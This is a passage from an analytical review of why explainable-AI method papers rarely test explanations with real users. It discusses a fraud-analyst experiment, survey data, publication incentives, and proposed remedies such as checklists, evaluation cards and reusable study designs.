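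Much of the material for the earlier period already exists. Moshkovitz and colleagues published the exact question they put to the model, and Nauta and colleagues' supplement lists many papers with user studies. Asking the model the same question about the 312 method papers would give an earlier share measured the same way as the 11%, and checking its answers against the listed papers would show how many user studies it misses. To measure false alarms, someone would have to read the papers, including appendices, that the model flagged but the supplement doesn't list. The comparison would use only method papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in both periods.

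The three conferences might not have published enough earlier papers for this. The researchers would need about 180 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22% to 11%. For a fall from 22% to 15%, they would need about 480 from each, more than Nauta and colleagues found at all twelve conferences.

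## Why real-task evaluation stays rare: costs, incentives and proposed remedies

Only about 5% of the method papers in Nauta and colleagues' sample tested explanations with domain experts. None of the surveys collected authors' reasons for choosing one kind of evaluation over another, but researchers usually explain why real-task tests are rare by saying that experts are expensive to recruit, ethics approval and conference deadlines leave little time, and reviewers prefer new methods and better benchmark scores. They also say that machine-learning researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction publish separately, and that a real test might show no benefit.

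Some of these reasons have more evidence than others. Experiments have shown that realistic tests take a lot of work and sometimes show no benefit, and one team has counted what influential papers emphasise. The arguments about ethics approval, deadlines and the fear of a bad result are plausible, but little data supports them.

### What a test with fraud analysts required

For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three professional analysts who review card payments to an online retailer. A model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, so the analysts mainly review the ones in between. They can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

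The team wanted real users, real data and a measure of success that mattered to the retailer. They also wanted to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the score. An earlier study with five anaesthetists had compared doctors who saw a model's predictions and explanations with doctors who saw neither, so it couldn't show whether the explanations had added anything. Testing that requires an extra condition with predictions but no explanations, and every condition takes more of the experts' time.

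Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to assign a separate group to each condition. They instead randomised the transactions and introduced the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

They don't report what the experiment cost, but their results allow a rough estimate of the analysts' time. The experiment had seven conditions with 500 transactions each, and the analysts took about 46 seconds per transaction, excluding a ten-minute penalty that the team added for every escalation. That makes about 45 hours of decisions, or 15 hours per analyst, plus the questions after each decision and the interviews at the end.

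The fifteen hours asked of each analyst were probably less of an obstacle than finding a company with suitable data, a working model and staff to spare. Chen and Talwalkar, who took part in the project, recall many logistical problems because the analysts had to take time from their regular work. This experience led them to begin a later project, on assigning reviewers to papers, with a simplified task and substitute participants.

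Ethics approval can add to the delay, since many universities require a review board to assess research with human participants before it begins. Mei and colleagues found that only 11% of the papers they read on human evaluation of generated text reported a board's decision. The remaining papers' authors may have been exempt, left the decision out of the paper or never asked for one, so the figure doesn't show whether approval delays studies.

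### A realistic test can find no benefit

The same three analysts had already taken part in an experiment reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021). There, the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. The analysts also couldn't escalate cases, and the researchers counted every error as equally serious.

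Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

regret = (3 × approved frauds + 0.8 × declined legitimate payments) / (4 × all legitimate payments),

where each term is the total dollar value of those payments. The 3 covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, which the team valued at three times the current one (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The 4 is the sale plus those future purchases. Approving a $100 fraud therefore costs $300, while declining a legitimate $100 payment costs $80.

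| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Seconds without the escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 | 38 |
| With TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 | 42 |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 | 49 |
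| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 | 53 |

None of the three real techniques significantly improved regret or accuracy over the score alone, and two of them significantly slowed the analysts down. Random and irrelevant explanations gave similar results. The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points but barely reduced regret, because it mainly helped the analysts avoid declining legitimate payments, which is the cheaper error.

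The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because with 500 decisions per condition, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about 5 percentage points. The results also come from three people at one retailer. The two studies differed in several ways, so nobody knows which change removed the apparent benefit.

Such a result could keep a paper on a new explanation method from being published, while easier tests are more likely to make the method look good. A researcher who had measured only confidence could have reported a success, because the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME.

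This gives inventors a reason to avoid realistic tests, but it doesn't show how many do. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers about the tests they decided against, abandoned or never published.

### Deadlines and reviewers

One argument is that conference deadlines favor proxy metrics. Researchers who change a heatmap method in the final week can recompute its deletion score overnight, but an experiment with radiologists would have to be repeated on the new version, which would take much longer. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest only "anecdotally" that cost and slowness deter machine-learning researchers from user studies. Comparing conference papers with papers in journals that have no submission deadlines could test the argument, as long as the papers covered similar methods and users.

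The evidence about reviewers is also indirect. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It recorded which qualities each paper presented as desirable, based on a sentence-by-sentence reading of the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% explained why the work met a need in society, and 68% mentioned no such need.

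Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win over reviewers, so these papers reveal what authors think reviewers want. That seems reasonable, but the study doesn't show what reviewers reward, because it includes no rejected papers. Most of the papers were probably not about XAI. The study also leaves out the sections that describe experiments, so some authors may have run user studies without emphasising them. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 77% of XAI papers propose a new method, but that doesn't show what reviewers reward either, because many researchers may prefer inventing methods to testing them.

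Official guidelines don't require reviewers to favour new methods over user studies. The review form for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists theoretical insights and well-supported empirical improvements as examples of significant contributions. A good user study could qualify as an empirical improvement, though reviewers might think first of benchmark scores. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to choose a contribution type, and the options include "Negative Results" and "Use-Inspired", which covers work on the needs of a specific application.

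Conference organisers can also be much more explicit about the evidence they want. According to CoRL's *instruction for reviewers* (2026), evaluation on real hardware is the strongest evidence reviewers can ask for when a method targets physical robots. An equivalent rule for XAI would make an experiment with radiologists the strongest evidence for a heatmap meant to help them. But reviewers may not judge papers the way organisers want.

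### Separate research communities

Researchers in human-computer interaction know how to design experiments with people, but they and the researchers who invent explanation methods mostly publish at different conferences. A machine-learning team may therefore have nobody who can run a good user study, and may expect others to run one later.

This division could reduce testing, or it could just move the tests to papers that the surveys of new methods don't count. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested techniques that were already several years old, and a survey of method papers would not count that experiment as a test of those techniques. None of the surveys followed new methods after publication to see how many were later tested on a real task.

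The two communities also struggle to agree on what to measure. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar that brought them together at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. Participants complained that researchers in human-computer interaction often found the technical criteria in an existing classification hard to interpret. One participant, Speith, had found that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI.

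### What 34 researchers and practitioners reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people with experience of XAI about a recent project. They analysed 34 responses, leaving out nine people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Most of the 34 (71%) worked in academia. One question asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, and they could choose several answers:

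| How they checked | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks for the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| A quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
| A user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| No check | 8 | 23.5% |

The 11.8% is close to the 11% of conference papers with a user study, but probably by coincidence. With 34 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 27%. Also, the question was about correctness, which user studies are poorly suited to test, so someone who had run one to measure usefulness might not have ticked that answer.

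When asked about difficulties, 15 people (44.1%) said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. This is the best evidence that uncertainty about method contributes to weak evaluation. The questionnaire didn't include recruiting participants, ethics approval, deadlines or reviewers as possible answers, so it can't be used to compare this cause with the others proposed.

When explaining how they had chosen a method, 18 respondents cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 (47.1%) cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research and testing. If a method can become popular without being tested on a real task, its inventors have less reason to run such a test.

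Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, which could have inflated the 76% who said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The effect on the number of user studies is harder to judge, since both enthusiasts and people who had carefully tested their explanations may have been keen to take part.

### Human evaluation is more common in text generation

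If deadlines and ethics approval were the main obstacles, they should also discourage human evaluation in neighbouring fields. Mei and colleagues' language models sorted papers on generating longer texts, such as summaries and dialogue, from the main language-processing conferences. Adding up their conference totals gives these yearly shares:

| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
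|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

Of the 3,620 papers, 1,891 (52%) had a human evaluation. People checked 356 of the papers the models had accepted and found that 72 were not about long-form generation or had no human evaluation. Even if all 72 had no human evaluation, the corrected share would be about 42%, still well above the 11% and 22% for user studies in XAI.

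The best comparison comes from a single conference, ACL 2025, where about 44% of the papers on long-form generation had a human evaluation, while Moshkovitz and colleagues found a user study in 20% of the XAI papers. The second figure seems to represent only 56 papers, and both figures depend on language models. But authors in both groups faced the same deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain why human evaluation is less common in XAI papers.

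The difference may arise because human evaluation of generated text is usually much simpler. In the papers Mei and colleagues read, people typically judged qualities such as coherence or correctness. The median study had three annotators and 170 samples, and some authors did the rating themselves. A team can do that in a few days without working with a hospital or a bank. Mei and colleagues didn't count real-task tests, which may be just as rare in text generation as in XAI.

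The fall in 2025 also suggests that cost matters. Half of the papers that people read in full used a language model as a judge, and a fifth of those used it to judge qualities that no person had assessed. Some researchers may be replacing human judges with cheaper models. But the number of long-form papers more than doubled in a year, so newcomers with different habits could also have lowered the share.

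### When a costly trial may not be worthwhile

It can be reasonable that few method papers include real-task tests. Most new methods will probably never reach a hospital or a bank, and testing a heatmap with radiologists wastes their time if it misrepresents the classifier. Stumpf and colleagues recommend first checking that explanations reflect the model and stay similar for similar inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise accept proxy metrics for immature methods.

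At the fraud analysts' pace, testing one method against the score alone, with 500 transactions in each condition, would take about 13 hours of expert time. If researchers published 100 new methods in a year, testing all of them would take 1,300 hours, and testing only the 10 most promising would take 130. Testing only those 10 might be a sensible use of experts' time, but a survey would then show real-task tests for only a tenth of the methods.

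This works only if researchers can recognise the promising methods in advance. The explanations helped neither Chen and Talwalkar's simulated users nor the real fraud analysts, but one matching negative result doesn't show that the simulation would identify a useful explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree with the view that XAI researchers should keep inventing methods and let the foundations follow, as happened in deep learning. They argue that deep-learning researchers could see their models' accuracy improve on shared benchmarks, whereas XAI has no equally clear signal of progress. If they are right, inventing more methods won't show which ones deserve a trial.

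The objection to costly trials is weakest for popular techniques such as LIME and SHAP. Many people already rely on them, so one trial could inform many projects, and their inventors can no longer say the methods are too new to test.

Of the 34 people who answered the questionnaire, 21 said their explanations were at least partly for machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Researchers don't need doctors to test such explanations, but they can still use a real task, such as finding and fixing a model's errors. Stumpf and colleagues point out that this test also needs a comparison group without explanations, because that group might improve the model just as much. Participants should be easier to find than radiologists, so recruitment is a weaker excuse for skipping the test. Research on model internals remains an exception when researchers don't claim that it helps anyone.

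### A checklist and an evaluation card

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions for authors of XAI papers:

1. Do they define precisely what the explanation is meant to achieve?
2. Could an experiment refute their claims?
3. Do they test faithfulness in a way that fits the purpose?
4. Do they describe a concrete application?
5. Do they evaluate the method with people in its intended setting?

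When the fifth isn't possible, they accept an automatic metric that researchers have validated for the same task. For example, one team could show that a heatmap score predicts how much radiologists' diagnoses improve, and others could then use the score without running their own experiment. This would spread the cost of one experiment over many papers, if the relationship held for other models and radiologists.

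The checklist gives authors little incentive to complete its fifth item, the expensive one. Srinivas says that missing some items doesn't make a paper bad, and admits that he and his co-authors don't always meet them. He is stricter only about claims that no experiment could refute. This is fair for early research, but an author in a hurry could satisfy the first four items and skip the fifth.

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found that researchers often introduce metrics without specifying what they measure, when they are valid or whether code is available. Different papers also use the same name for different metrics. They report that evaluation relies heavily on proxy metrics, although they also cite a survey by Mohseni and colleagues in which the most common measure was the performance of people working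 with AI. They don't explain how they chose the eleven surveys or give a combined count.

One proposed remedy is the XAI Evaluation Card, a one-page form for authors who introduce a metric. Authors state which property the metric measures, which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluation levels it belongs to, what it assumes, how someone could game it, when it fails and how it relates to other metrics. The card would make it harder to present a proxy metric as evidence about users.

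But most XAI papers wouldn't need a card, since Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only about 17% propose a new metric. For validation, Gipiškis and Kurasova ask about a metric's sensitivity, stability and correlation with other metrics. They don't specifically ask whether it predicts how well people do a task, which readers would need to know before accepting it in place of a user study.

Their form also has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better. In their example card for the deletion metric, they warn that a method could get a "high" score by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. In the metric's original definition, though, a good heatmap has a low score. They may have had an inverted version in mind.

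Neither team reports that a conference has adopted its proposal. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use. Moshkovitz and colleagues presented their checklist at ICML 2026, so few papers that used it can have come out by October.

Experience in text generation suggests that voluntary forms have limited effect. Language-processing researchers already have reproducibility checklists and data sheets for human evaluation. Yet the median paper that Mei and colleagues read reported only 7 of 20 basic details about its human evaluation, and none of the papers had used a power analysis to choose a sample size. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in the checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Reporting may have been worse before the checklists, but the study doesn't go back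 far enough to tell.

### Reusable experiment designs

The Dagstuhl participants tried to make the experiments themselves easier to run. They outlined three designs that other researchers could adapt.

In the first, medical experts see 20 images of tumours or skin lesions, of which the model has misclassified about three. They correct the model's answers with or without explanations. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it improves. In the second, people see one of six versions of the interface for an AI system that screens job applicants, then judge whether the system is fair.

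The third comes closest to a real-task test of decision support. A nurse has one free intensive-care bed and must choose among ten patients. She first decides alone, then sees the model's ranking and makes a final choice. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, while two other groups also see an explanation, with a different kind for each group. The model is right in 80% of cases, so the researchers can check whether explanations help nurses reject bad advice as well as follow good advice.

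These outlines could save a machine-learning team much of the work of choosing conditions and measures. They would help most with not knowing how to check an explanation, a problem that 15 of the 34 respondents reported. But they are not ready to run, because the triage design doesn't specify how many decisions each nurse makes, and researchers still have to find suitable patient data and build the model.

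Researchers also have to recruit the nurses. For the hiring study, the participants suggest people from an online platform could play job applicants, but doubt this would work for hiring managers. Role play makes the study cheaper but less realistic. The design also relies mostly on questionnaires, so a team could follow it without measuring anyone's decisions.

With a shared design, several hospitals could also run the same experiment with a few nurses each. Researchers could then combine the results, and no single team would have to find a large sample.

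### Credit for user studies as contributions

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want reviewers to treat problem formulation, evaluation design and work on how people use a system as substantial contributions in their own right. This addresses incentives more directly than a form does, because a researcher who can publish a good experiment whatever its outcome has less to fear from a null result than the method's inventor does.

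Conferences have begun to offer submission categories that suit real-task evaluations. NeurIPS (2026) has "Negative Results" and "Use-Inspired" paper types, and a separate track for evaluations and datasets. A study of how three popular explanation methods affect fraud analysts' decisions might fit any of these, depending on its framing. The categories aren't specific to XAI, and they don't show that reviewers value user studies.

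If this remedy worked, surveys of method papers might not show it, because the new tests would appear in separate papers. NeurIPS could provide better evidence by publishing how many submissions of each type it receives and accepts, and how many of them include experiments with people.
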